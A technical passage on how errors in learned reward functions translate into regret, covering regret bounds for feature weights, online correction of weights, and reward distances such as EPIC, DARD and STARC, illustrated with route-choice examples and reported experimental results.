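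An incomplete list of paths can still be useful, because a person's choices matter only for the paths that are serious candidates. Wilde, Blidaru and colleagues (2020), in *Improving user specifications for robot behavior through active preference learning*, tested this kind of learning on people who had drawn traffic rules for a transport robot in an industrial facility. There were again too many possible paths to list, but after each person had made at most 20 choices between pairs of paths, the robot's performance had improved by 14% on average.

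## How much reward an error in the weights costs, in the same task and in new ones

When the true weights and the machine's estimate lie in different equivalence regions, the machine chooses a different trajectory from the one the person wants. The person's regret then depends on how wrong the weights are and how much the two trajectories differ. For rewards of the form w · φ, a short calculation shows how the two combine.

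### The regret inequality

As before, w is the person's weight vector and w′ is the machine's estimate. Let φ be the features of the trajectory that is optimal for w, and φ′ those of the trajectory that is optimal for w′. The person's regret is w · φ − w · φ′. If a person with weights w′ relied on a machine that used w, that person's regret would be w′ · φ′ − w′ · φ. Adding these two regrets gives

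Regret(w, w′) + Regret(w′, w) = (w − w′) · (φ − φ′).

Neither regret can be negative, because each trajectory is optimal for its own weights, so neither can exceed the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths. Therefore

Regret(w, w′) ≤ (w − w′) · (φ − φ′) ≤ ‖w − w′‖ · ‖φ − φ′‖,

so regret is at most the weight distance times the behaviour distance. On the map with three routes, the numbers are as follows.

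| True w, estimate | Regret | Regret with roles swapped | Sum | Weight distance × behaviour distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36, 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.0424 × 5.83 = 0.247 |
| 0.10, 0.39 | 2.20 | 0.12 | 2.32 | 0.410 × 5.83 = 2.39 |
| 0.36, 0.70 | 1.96 | 2.80 | 4.76 | 0.481 × 9.90 = 4.76 |
| 0.39, 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.368 × 0 = 0 |

For the traveller with w = 0.36 and an estimate of 0.39, Abbeel and Ng's inequality limits the loss to 4.28, while the regret inequality limits it to 0.247. The regret inequality gives a lower limit because it multiplies the behaviour distance by the length of the error in the weights, whereas Abbeel and Ng's multiplies it by the length of the whole weight vector.

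Bärmann, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *An Online-Learning Approach to Inverse Optimization*, call the person's regret the solution error, the other regret (w′ · φ′ − w′ · φ) the objective error, and their sum the total error. Once the machine has seen what the person does, it can calculate the objective error from its own weights and the two trajectories, but it would need to know w to calculate the solution error.

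A small objective error does not imply a small regret. Travellers with w = 0.36 and w = 0.10 both take Safe, and if a machine's estimate is 0.39, the objective error is 0.12 for each. But if the machine chooses the route, it takes Middle, and the traveller with 0.36 loses 0.12 while the traveller with 0.10 loses 2.20. The objective error also depends on the length of w′. Dividing the machine's weights by ten reduces the objective error to 0.012, but the machine still takes Middle and both travellers lose as much as before. For this reason, *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* (2026) measures success by the person's regret.

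### Why crossing a boundary costs little at first

When an estimate crosses the boundary between Safe and Middle, the behaviour distance jumps from 0 to 5.83. The weight distance can still be tiny at that point, and regret is then near zero because it is at most the product of the two distances.

In this case the regret exactly equals the length of the jump times the distance from the true weights to the boundary. For the traveller with w = 0.36, whose true weights are 0.0206 from the boundary, the regret is 0.0206 × 5.83 = 0.12. The traveller with w = 0.10 loses far more from the same jump because their true weights are much further from the boundary.

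A small error in the weights therefore makes no difference to most travellers and reduces the others' reward only slightly. Suppose travellers' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the machine always overestimates w by 0.03. Only the 6% of travellers whose weights are less than 0.03 below one of the two boundaries get the wrong route, and none of them loses more than 0.24. The average loss over all travellers is 0.0063. If the machine overestimates w by 0.06, twice as many travellers get the wrong route and they lose twice as much on average, so the average loss over all travellers rises fourfold to 0.025. This is an instance of the quadratic growth that Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues proved.

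### What alignment guarantees

Theorem 1 of Wilde and Alonso-Mora seems at first to contradict the regret inequality. They prove that, for an estimate whose alignment with the true weights is arbitrarily close but not equal to 1, the difference between the best reward and the reward obtained is unbounded. They add that the same proof works for the mean squared error.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove the result in a supplement. The following construction, which may differ from theirs, also proves it. If w and w′ point in different directions, there is a vector v for which w · v is positive and w′ · v is negative. Take a task instance with two trajectories, the first with features 0 and the second with features Lv, where L is positive. The person gets L(w · v) more reward from the second trajectory, but the machine chooses the first. By increasing L, we can make the regret as large as we like without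 changing either weight vector.

This agrees with the regret inequality because the behaviour distance grows in proportion to L. The theorem requires task instances in which features can differ without limit. Multiplying every time and risk on the map by 100 has the same effect. The boundaries and the alignment of 0.998 between 0.36 and 0.39 don't change, but the regret rises from 0.12 to 12.

If the features have a limited range, alignment does limit the regret. Let D be the largest distance between the features of any two trajectories in the task instance. Multiplying w′ by a positive number leaves the machine's choice unchanged, so the inequality holds for every positive multiple of w′. As long as the alignment α is positive, the multiple closest to w is at a distance of ‖w‖√(1 − α²), which gives

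Regret(w, w′) ≤ ‖w‖ · √(1 − α²) · D.

The rewards of any two trajectories differ by at most ‖w‖ · D. Even an alignment of 0.98 allows a regret of up to 20% of that limit. Reducing this to 2% would require an alignment of 0.9998.

In tasks with many steps, small differences in features add up. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that has learned a policy for one set of weights and must now act under another set in the same surroundings. If the features at each step have a length of at most φₘₐₓ, their discounted total has a length of at most φₘₐₓ/(1 − γ). Two policies can then differ by at most twice that, and the regret inequality becomes

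Regret(w, w′) ≤ 2φₘₐₓ ‖w − w′‖ / (1 − γ).

Barreto and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for several stored policies and for errors in their estimated values. Raising the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases 2/(1 − γ) from 20 to 200, so the same error in the weights can reduce the reward by up to ten times as much. Barreto and colleagues note that the bound depends on the chosen features, and they ask how to define features so that nearby weights lead to similar policies.

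### Relative regret depends on the ratios of the weights

Making the journey 100 times as large raises the absolute regret to 12, but the relative regret stays at 3% because the cost of the best route also grows 100 times. When every feature is a nonnegative cost, as in this task, we can bound the relative regret without limiting the size of the features.

Assume that all the weights are positive, and divide each true weight by its estimate. Let a be the smallest of these ratios wᵢ/w′ᵢ and b the largest. The true cost of any trajectory is then between a and b times its estimated cost. The machine chooses the trajectory with the lowest estimated cost, so the true cost of its choice is at most b times the estimated cost of the person's favourite. That estimated cost is in turn at most 1/a times the favourite's true cost. Hence

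true cost of the machine's choice / lowest possible true cost ≤ b/a.

For a traveller with w = 0.36 and an estimate of 0.39, the ratios are 0.92 for time and 1.05 for risk, so b/a is 1.14. This traveller's cost is therefore at most 14% above the lowest possible on any map where times and risks are not negative.

Alignment can be very high even when b/a is large. Suppose the true weight on time is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.001. The alignment is 0.99996, but b/a is about 10. Suppose also that a new map has only two routes, a detour that takes 900 units of time and has no risk, and a shortcut that has a risk of 1 and takes almost no time. The machine estimates a penalty of 0.9 for the detour and 0.999 for the shortcut, so it takes the detour. The traveller's true penalty is then 9 instead of 0.99. When a person cares only slightly about a feature, a tenfold error in its weight may barely change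 the direction of the weight vector, but that feature may dominate the next task.

### The same two estimates on two journeys

Two estimates with the same alignment and the same b/a can still lead to different regrets. In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's earlier example of a simulated vehicle, the regrets differ even though both estimates have an alignment of 0.98 and a b/a of 1.5. The vehicle follows Dubins paths, which are made of straight lines and circular arcs, and the planner can choose the radius of the arcs within limits. The table lists the rewards alongside the regrets given earlier.

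| Weights on length and jerk | Reward on journey 1 | Regret on journey 1 | Reward on journey 2 | Regret on journey 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 (the user's) | −5.84 | 0 | −3.39 | 0 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −5.92 | 0.08 | −3.56 | 0.17 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | −6.36 | 0.52 | −3.39 | 0 |

The published table gives the estimate (0.6, 0.4) a relative reward of .1 on journey 2. This must be a misprint for 1, because the vehicle earned the full reward and its regret was zero.

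We can use the regrets to work out how far the paths must have moved. On journey 1, the path for (0.6, 0.4) has a regret of 0.52 under equal weights, so its length and jerk add up to 1.04 more than those of the user's path. It must also be at least as good as the user's path under the weights (0.6, 0.4). Together, these conditions mean that it is at least 2.1 units shorter and has at least 3.1 units more jerk. The same calculation for the estimate (0.4, 0.6) gives a path at least 0.5 units longer with at least 0.3 units less jerk. These are only minimum changes, but they show how equal errors in opposite directions can have unequal effects.

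On journey 2 the estimate (0.6, 0.4) was the better of the two. By Theorem 2, a high relative reward in a training instance does not guarantee any relative reward above 0 in a test instance. For example, suppose a traveller has w = 0.3 and the machine's estimate is 0.001. On the map with three routes, both weights lead to Safe, so the relative reward is 1. On the map with a detour and a shortcut, the machine takes the detour, which has a cost of 270 for the traveller instead of 0.7, and the relative reward falls to 0.003.

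The loss is so large because the equivalence region of Safe, unlike that of Middle, includes weights near zero. If the traveller takes Middle, any estimate in that region gives zero regret on the same map, but some limit the loss on new maps better than others. The value that minimises the worst possible b/a is 0.523. With this estimate, the cost of the traveller's route is never more than 83% above the lowest possible, again assuming that times and risks are not negative. Wilde and Alonso-Mora suggest an adjustment of this kind as future work, in which the machine would choose, from the weights that do equally well in training, those that do best in the worst test instance.

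### How closely the measures agree in simulations

A worst case may be rare, so Wilde and Alonso-Mora also tested how well the measures agree on randomly generated users and task instances. They used three tasks:

- a vehicle on Dubins paths, with length, jerk and closeness to people as features
- a car on a road with another vehicle, with four features
- a robot arm that serves drinks, with eight features that describe the choice of drink and the way the arm moves over a plate and a stove

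For each task they drew 100 weight vectors with every weight between 0 and 1. They picked some of these as users and treated all 100 as possible estimates of each user's weights, without running any learning algorithm. Repeating this with 40 random seeds gave 1,000 pairs of a user and a task instance. For each pair they calculated the correlation between alignment and relative reward across the estimates. They also used one instance for training and measured how relative reward in that instance correlates with relative reward in other instances.

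The table gives the mean correlations. Pearson's coefficient measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and Spearman's measures only how well two rankings agree.

| Task | Alignment and reward, Pearson | Alignment and reward, Spearman | Training and test reward, Pearson | Training and test reward, Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins vehicle | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Driving | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
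| Serving drinks | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Individual results varied widely around the means. For driving, the Pearson correlation between alignment and reward ranged from −0.39 to 0.96. For some users and instances, the relationship was nearly linear. In other cases, almost every estimate with an alignment above 0.5 was close to optimal, so alignment understated the quality of the estimates. For one user of the Dubins vehicle, alignment overstated it, since estimates with an alignment of about 0.95 earned less than a quarter of the reward on a normalised scale.

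Alignment is the same in every task instance, so its correlation with reward also indicates how well it predicts reward in new instances. For the Dubins vehicle, training reward is hardly a better predictor than alignment, and its Spearman correlation is slightly lower. Training reward is a much better predictor for serving drinks, where the median Pearson correlation between training and test reward is 0.91, although the lowest is −0.21.

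Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that neither measure is a reliable indicator. For driving, that judgement is somewhat harsh on training reward. A Spearman correlation of 0.76 means that estimates that do better in training usually do better in testing too. The size of the difference can't be predicted, but choosing between two estimates only requires knowing which is better.

A similar mismatch occurs when the learned reward function is not a weighted sum of given features. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) compared how well several learned reward functions ranked 400 held-out demonstrations. Two of them matched the true ranking better than two others did, but agents trained on them behaved far worse. The paper suggests that a reward function can correlate strongly with the true one overall while being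 wrong in a small but critical set of states.

### An earlier study with a much higher correlation

The 2020 paper on maximum regret by Wilde and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about training performance, using the same driving simulator and number of features. They took one traffic scene as the training case and made five test cases by changing the other car's initial state. They generated 40 users and 200 estimates of each user's weights. The path error in testing had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with the path error in training, a form of relative regret, but only 0.28 with the weight error, (1 − α)/2.

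With additional features such as acceleration and sideways movement, the correlations were 0.80 for path error and 0.27 for weight error. A third task involved a mobile robot on a map where a user had marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable for robots. Neither the path error nor the weight error in training correlated with the path error on journeys between other points.

Wilde and colleagues attribute the mobile robot result to the robot's local features. Each weight belongs to one area, so a journey gives information only about the areas that affect the choice of path. A new journey may depend on weights that made no difference to the old one. In the driving task, by contrast, features such as speed and distance to the other car matter in every scene.

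In both studies, weight error or alignment predicts reward poorly. The results differ on how well training performance predicts test performance in the driving task, with a Pearson correlation of 0.92 in the earlier study and an average of 0.48 in the later one. No experiment has isolated the cause of this difference, so the following explanations are inferences from the studies' designs.

One possible cause is the way the studies combined users. The later study calculated a correlation for each user and pair of instances and then averaged them, while the earlier one reported a single correlation for each task, apparently with all users pooled. Pooling can produce a high correlation even when there is none for any individual user. Suppose one user's training and test errors are each either 0.1 or 0.3, another's are each either 0.7 or 0.9, and all four combinations are equally common for each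 user. The correlation is zero for each user but 0.9 for both together. The pooled correlation is high because the second user's errors are larger in every scene, so it doesn't help in choosing between two estimates for the same user.

The test cases in the earlier study may also have been more alike, since they differed only in the initial state of one car. The later study used randomly generated instances. In two of the five driving instances it shows, almost every estimate was close to optimal for four of the five users. When nearly all estimates do equally well, a few poor ones can determine the correlation.

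The earlier study also drew simulated users' weights from all directions, so some weights were negative and some users wanted the car not to follow the road. An estimate with the wrong sign for such a feature would probably do badly in every scene, which would strengthen the correlation between training and testing. The later study allowed only weights between 0 and 1.

The earlier study also reports that the path error in testing was zero whenever the weight error was at most 0.01, which corresponds to an alignment of at least 0.98. The estimates for the Dubins vehicle also had an alignment of 0.98, yet one of them had a relative loss of 8% on journey 1. The alignment needed depends on the task, as the regret inequality suggests.

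### Correcting the weights after each new task

Theorem 2 concerns an estimate that stays the same after training. The outlook is much better if the machine sees, after every task, what the person would have done and corrects its weights. Bärmann and colleagues study this setting, and one of their methods uses the simple update

new w′ = w′ − η(φ′ − φ),

where η is a small positive step size. Suppose the machine has weights of 0.39 on time and 0.61 on risk and takes Middle, after which the traveller says that Safe would have been better. The difference φ′ − φ is (5, −3). With η = 0.01, the new weights are 0.34 on time and 0.64 on risk, and the machine would now take Safe.

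The identity for the two regrets explains why such corrections work. Expanding the squared distance between the new weights and the true ones gives

new distance² = old distance² − 2η (w′ − w) · (φ′ − φ) + η² ‖φ′ − φ‖².

The product in the middle is the sum of the two regrets. A mistake with large regret therefore moves the weights much closer to the true ones, if η is small enough. In the example, where the true weight on time is 0.36, the squared distance falls from 0.0018 to 0.0004.

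Squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the total of all these reductions has a limit. Let D₀ be the initial weight distance and K the largest behaviour distance in any task. Summing over T tasks shows that

total regret ≤ D₀²/(2η) + ηTK²/2,

which equals D₀K√T for the best choice of η. The average regret per task is then at most D₀K/√T. With D₀ = 0.5 and K = 10, this is 0.5 after 100 tasks and 0.05 after 10,000. The guarantee of Bärmann and colleagues has the same form, and it holds even if an adversary chooses each task after seeing how the machine has behaved so far.

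The learned weights may never become accurate. In an example from Bärmann and colleagues, the true weights are (0, 1) and every available option scores 0 on the first feature. A machine with weights of (0.99, 0.01) always acts optimally, so it never receives a correction, although its weights are almost as wrong as they can be. If a later task offered options that differ in the first feature, the machine could make a serious mistake, and it would learn only then.

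Later work has improved the bound. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) described an efficient method whose total regret grows in proportion to n ln T, where n is the number of features. They also proved that no method can guarantee less than a constant multiple of n. For M-convex problems, Oki and Sakaue (2026) obtained a bound proportional to n log n, with no dependence on T, in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*. According to *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026), Dewasurendra (2026) then proved a bound proportional to n for any closed and bounded set of options, which matches the lower limit. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (2026) describes a deterministic method with a bound of the same order that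 needs only one run of the planner and about n² arithmetic operations per task.

A finite bound means that the total regret stays below a fixed amount R, even over an infinite sequence of tasks. For any ε > 0, at most R/ε of those tasks can have regret above ε. But the bound does not limit when these tasks occur, so a machine can complete a thousand journeys without a mistake and still lose a lot of reward on the next. The number of mistakes can also be infinite if their regret shrinks quickly enough. If every wrong choice has a regret of at least Δ > 0, there can be at most R/Δ mistakes. Bärmann and colleagues call such tasks Δ-stable.

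These results assume that the features have a limited range and that the person supplies the right answer after every task, so they do not contradict Theorem 1 or Theorem 2. Sakaue and colleagues also allow for wrong answers. If the person's choices lose a total of S compared with the best ones, the bound gains a term proportional to √(S n ln T). In that case they measure the machine's regret against the person's choices, which may earn less than the best available reward.

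## Distances that ignore differences without effect on behaviour

Alignment and the other weight distances compare reward functions that use the same features. Reward functions often take other forms, such as a neural network that gives a number R(s, a, s′) to every transition from state s to state s′ by action a. Two such networks can give different numbers to almost every transition and still lead to the same behaviour. Researchers have therefore designed distances that remove differences that cannot affect behaviour before comparing the reward functions.

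### Changes that keep all policies in the same order

Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This multiplies the expected total reward J(π) of every policy π by that number, so it does not change how the policies rank.

Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of each transition from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Suppose γ = 0.9 and a traveller passes through an inn with a potential of 5, while every other state has a potential of 0. The traveller gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 on reaching the inn and loses 5 on leaving it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 4.5 and the total discounted reward stays the same. On an endless trajectory, all the potentials cancel in this way except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case, with Φ = c/(γ − 1)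 in every state.

Redistribution over next states moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average reward. If a ferry is on time 80% of the time, adding 1 to the reward when it is on time and subtracting 4 when it is late leaves the average unchanged, because 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0. Transitions that never happen can have any reward.

Redistribution is harmless only under particular transition probabilities. If the ferry starts running late half the time, the same change results in a loss of 1.5 per crossing. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) recounts a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that potential shaping preserves the optimal policies under all transition probabilities. They also proved that any other added term will, for some reward function and some transition probabilities, make an entirely different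 set of policies optimal.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) builds on a theorem that, for a fixed environment, two reward functions put all policies in the same order exactly when scaling, shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other.

### Canonicalise, normalise, measure

The Euclidean (L2) distance between two lists of rewards ignores none of these changes. A traveller with w = 0.36 assigns the rewards (−3.88, −4, −5.84) to Safe, Middle and Fast. Multiplying these rewards by 10 gives a list that is about 73 away from the original but ranks all policies identically. Multiplying them by 0.01 and by −0.01 gives two lists that are 0.16 apart but rank all policies in opposite orders.

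A reward pseudometric avoids both errors in three steps. It first canonicalises each reward function, replacing it with one standard representative of all the functions that differ from it only by shaping and, in some versions, redistribution. It then normalises each representative by dividing it by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. Finally, it measures the distance between the two results.

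If the traveller chooses one of the three routes every day and there is only one state, shaping can only add the same constant to every reward, so we canonicalise by subtracting the average reward. For w = 0.36, this gives (0.69, 0.57, −1.27), and dividing by the vector's length gives (0.45, 0.37, −0.82). For w = 0.39, the same steps give (0.36, 0.45, −0.81). The distance between the two normalised vectors is 0.12, and multiplying either traveller's rewards by 10 doesn't change it. The maximum distance is 2, which is the distance between a reward function and its negative.

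### One distance for all environments

With many states, canonicalising is harder because each state can have its own potential. Gleave and colleagues solve this in EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, by replacing each reward function with

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of s by 1 lowers both R(s, a, s′) and the average of R(s, A, S′) by 1. The formula subtracts that average, so the two changes cancel. The term with s′ cancels the potential of s′ in the same way, and the last term removes constants.

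EPIC then normalises and measures in one operation. With ρ for the correlation between the two canonical reward functions over a chosen set of transitions, called the coverage distribution,

D(R₁, R₂) = √((1 − ρ)/2).

This runs from 0 to 1 and is half the Euclidean distance between the normalised functions, so the travellers with 0.36 and 0.39 have an EPIC distance of 0.06. Gleave and colleagues prove that someone with reward function R₁ who gets the optimal policy for R₂ has

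regret ≤ 16K ‖R₁‖₂ D(R₁, R₂) / (1 − γ).

The factor ‖R₁‖₂ is the typical size of the rewards. K is large enough that, at every time step, no transition is more than K times as likely under either optimal policy as it is under the coverage distribution. The bound is therefore weak if the coverage distribution gives little probability to transitions that these policies use.

Gleave and colleagues deliberately leave transition probabilities out of the formula for C. Suppose a person ranks three places X, Y, Z from best to worst, and a machine has learned the ranking X, Z, Y. The machine goes to the right place until X becomes unreachable, and then it goes to the worst one. Gleave and colleagues also compare two reward functions in a small grid, one with a penalised path next to a cliff and one without the same danger. The two have the same optimal policy if every step goes where the agent intends,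 but different optimal policies if the ground is slippery. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27 in both cases.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether the distance predicts performance. They learned reward functions for a simulated point that must get round a wall to reach a goal, then trained new policies on each reward function, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives each learned function's EPIC distance from the true reward function, computed with random movement as the coverage distribution, and the true reward that the policies earned.

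| Reward function | EPIC distance | Reward, original maze | Reward, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.0001 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

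Among the learned reward functions, a small distance goes with good performance in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues designed a reward function, Mirage, to make the method fail. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than the real goal does. Random movement rarely reaches that state, so the distance computed from random movement is tiny, even though the policy trained on Mirage fails. With a coverage distribution that mixes random and expert movement, the distance rises to 0.397. A low distance is therefore evidence only about the transitions included in the comparison.

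### What the dynamics add

EPIC pairs states at random, and many of the resulting transitions are physically impossible. A learned reward function has seen no data on, for instance, a household robot that jumps across a room in one step, so its value there is arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw next states from a model of the environment. Their distance, DARD, uses

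C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is a state that can follow s′. The remaining steps are the same as in EPIC. The last term can still involve impossible transitions from S′ to S″, but these usually connect nearby states.

On a simulated robot arm, policies trained on a reward function learned from reward labels earned 82.3, and policies trained on one learned from preferences earned 32.8. With random movement as coverage, EPIC put the worse function slightly closer to the true reward, at 0.165 against 0.182 for the better one. DARD ordered them correctly, at 0.064 for the worse function and 0.050 for the better one, but the gap is too small to indicate that performance falls by more than half. In a task with bouncing balls, a learned function that trained policies as well as the shaped true reward had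 an EPIC distance of 0.690 and a DARD distance of 0.028.

Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works badly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, as in robot tasks with very short time steps, because noise in the learned reward function then dominates the comparison. They also assume that the environment will not change much after the comparison. A robot that may meet slippery ground needs EPIC, which compares rewards over a wider range of transitions, provided that the robot's reward function gives sensible values for those transitions.

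Skalse and colleagues make the more basic objection that C(R) may not be a shaped version of R, and may even rank policies differently, because DARD's last term depends on s and s′ together, while a potential depends on a single state. They also construct an environment in which three states follow one another in a fixed cycle. Two reward functions give 0 to every possible transition and differ only on impossible ones. All policies are equally good under both, but the DARD distance between the two reward functions is positive.

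### Bounds on regret from both sides

These objections raise the question of what a good distance should guarantee. Skalse and colleagues answer with two conditions on a pseudometric d. It is sound if there is a constant U such that, whenever R₂ rates a policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

The left side is what a person with reward function R₁ loses when a machine that follows R₂ moves from π₁ to π₂. The bracket is the difference in value, for that person, between the best and worst policies. If the pseudometric is sound, a small distance therefore guarantees that the loss is small relative to this difference. The regret inequality for weights also gives an upper bound on the loss, but only for reward functions that use the same features.

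The pseudometric is complete if there is a positive constant L such that, for every R₁ and R₂, some pair of policies with J₂(π₂) ≥ J₂(π₁) has

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≥ L · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂).

A large distance then guarantees that a large loss is possible. By definition, d must also be zero if all policies have the same value under each of the two reward functions.

STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of pseudometrics that remove redistribution as well as shaping. One way to canonicalise for STARC is to fix any policy π, compute the value V(s) that it earns from each state, and take

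C(R)(s, a, s′) = E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

with S′ drawn from the states that can follow s and a. The average over S′ removes redistribution, and V plays the part of a potential. Skalse and colleagues prove that every STARC pseudometric is sound and complete, and that its distance is zero exactly when two reward functions order all policies alike. They also prove that any two sound and complete pseudometrics are bilipschitz equivalent, which means that each is at most a constant times the other. In this sense STARC is the only solution. The constants can be large, however, so two STARC distances can still disagree about which of two estimates is closer to the truth.

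EPIC satisfies neither condition. Suppose a commuter chooses between a ferry and a bridge each day, and the next day's weather is equally likely to be fine or wet whatever the choice. One reward function gives 1 for the ferry and −1 for the bridge. It also adds 10 if fine weather follows the ferry or wet weather follows the bridge, and subtracts 10 otherwise. A second function has the same weather terms but swaps the values for the ferry and the bridge. The weather terms average zero for either choice, so the two functions rank all policies in opposite orders. But with all transitions equally likely, their EPIC distance is only 0.10, because the canonical form keeps the large weather terms they share. DARD also gives 0.10. STARC averages the weather terms away, which leaves a reward function and its negative, so the distance is 2.

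Gleave and colleagues' regret bound holds here but is too loose to be useful. The weather terms inflate ‖R₁‖₂, so the bound is at least 32/(1 − γ), while the commuter can lose at most 2/(1 − γ). For this reason, Skalse and colleagues argue for comparing a loss with the gap between the best and worst policies instead of with the size of the rewards.

Gleave and colleagues had already noted that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, the choice of policy may not matter, however different the reward functions are. STARC avoids this limit because it defines a separate distance for each environment. A small STARC distance therefore guarantees nothing if the transition probabilities change, although one can recompute the distance for the new environment.

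### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 distances, each combining a way of canonicalising, normalising and measuring, on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. They used random environments with 32 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.95, and calculated how each distance correlated with the regret between optimal policies.

| Distance | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| EPIC | 0.778 |
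| DARD | 0.782 |
| STARC, L2 norm | 0.856 |
| STARC, L1 norm | 0.873 |

The L1 norm adds up absolute values instead of squares. STARC's canonicalisation beat EPIC's in 40 of 42 comparisons that used the same normalisation and distance. Normalisation and distance also matter. When Skalse and colleagues kept EPIC's canonical form but used the largest entry for both, the correlation fell to 0.052. These results concern random environments, and the measured regret covers only optimal policies, whereas soundness and completeness concern every pair of policies.

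Large environments require sampling, which can badly distort the distances. On a simulated arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward function and a shaped copy, where the exact value is 0, and 1.71 between the true reward function and its negative, where the exact value is 2. They suggest that noise inflates the estimates because the calculation adds up absolute values, but this cannot explain why the second estimate is too low. Independent noise in the two canonical functions would explain both errors, because it weakens any correlation, positive or negative, and so moves every distance towards √2 (about 1.41), the value for unrelated reward functions. The estimates still put the reward functions in the expected order.

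### The angle between projected rewards

We can split any reward function into a part that runs along the polytope of occupancy measures and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part adds the same amount to every policy's expected return. Projecting two reward functions onto the linear space parallel to the polytope removes this part, and measuring the angle between the projections ignores their scale. Skalse and colleagues explain that every STARC distance is bilipschitz equivalent to this angle.

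The angle between two projected reward functions affects how much regret can result from optimising one instead of the other. When the angle is small, nearly every move across the polytope that raises one reward also raises the other. The exceptions are moves almost at right angles to both, which change either reward very little. As the angle widens, some moves raise one reward and lower the other by a large amount. The regret possible at a given angle also depends on the polytope's shape, which is one reason the guarantees contain constants.

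For the daily choice of route, the polytope is a triangle with corners Safe, Middle and Fast, and projecting a reward function means subtracting its average. The travellers with 0.36 and 0.39 have weight vectors 3° apart and projected rewards 7° apart. For the travellers with 0.39 and 0.65, the weight vectors are 29° apart and the projected rewards are 114° apart. This last angle is so wide because the two travellers disagree strongly about Safe and Fast, even though both like Middle best.

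### The same best policy at a large distance

STARC therefore gives a large distance between the travellers with weights 0.39 and 0.65, although each one's optimal route is also optimal for the other. In the table, the smaller weight is the true one and the larger is the machine's estimate.

| Measure | 0.36 and 0.39 | 0.39 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal routes | Safe and Middle | Middle and Middle |
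| STARC distance, from 0 to 2 | 0.12 | 1.68 |
| Regret of the estimate's optimal policy | 0.12 | 0 |
| Largest loss from a move the estimate favours | 13% of the range | over 99% of the range |

The last row gives the loss that soundness and completeness refer to. Suppose the traveller with 0.39 takes Middle on 95% of days and Safe on the other 5%. This policy earns −4.11 on average under the estimate of 0.65, and Fast earns −4.10, so a machine that follows the estimate could switch to Fast as an improvement. The traveller would then lose 1.65 out of a possible 1.66. If the machine instead searched until it found the best policy for the estimate, it would take Middle every day and the traveller would lose nothing.

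The difference between the two reward functions could still affect behaviour, because real training often stops before it reaches an optimal policy, and Middle may be closed one day. But for a planner that always finds the best route on a fixed map, the difference has no effect, so STARC is too strict in assigning a distance of 1.68.

No pseudometric can be both sound and complete if these conditions are defined by the regret between optimal policies alone. Consider travellers with 0.10, 0.374 and 0.39. The first two both want Safe, so the regret between them is zero and completeness requires the distance between them to be zero. The traveller with 0.374 loses only 0.008 by following the estimate 0.39, so completeness requires that distance to be tiny. By the triangle inequality, 0.10 and 0.39 must then also be very close, yet the traveller with 0.10 loses 2.20 by following the estimate 0.39.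 Moving 0.374 closer to the boundary at 0.375 shrinks the loss of 0.008 towards zero, so no choice of constants can satisfy both conditions. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition of regret as fairly strong and suggest that a weaker one might allow more permissive distances. This example shows that the weaker definition cannot consider only optimal policies.

### Comparing reward functions from few transitions

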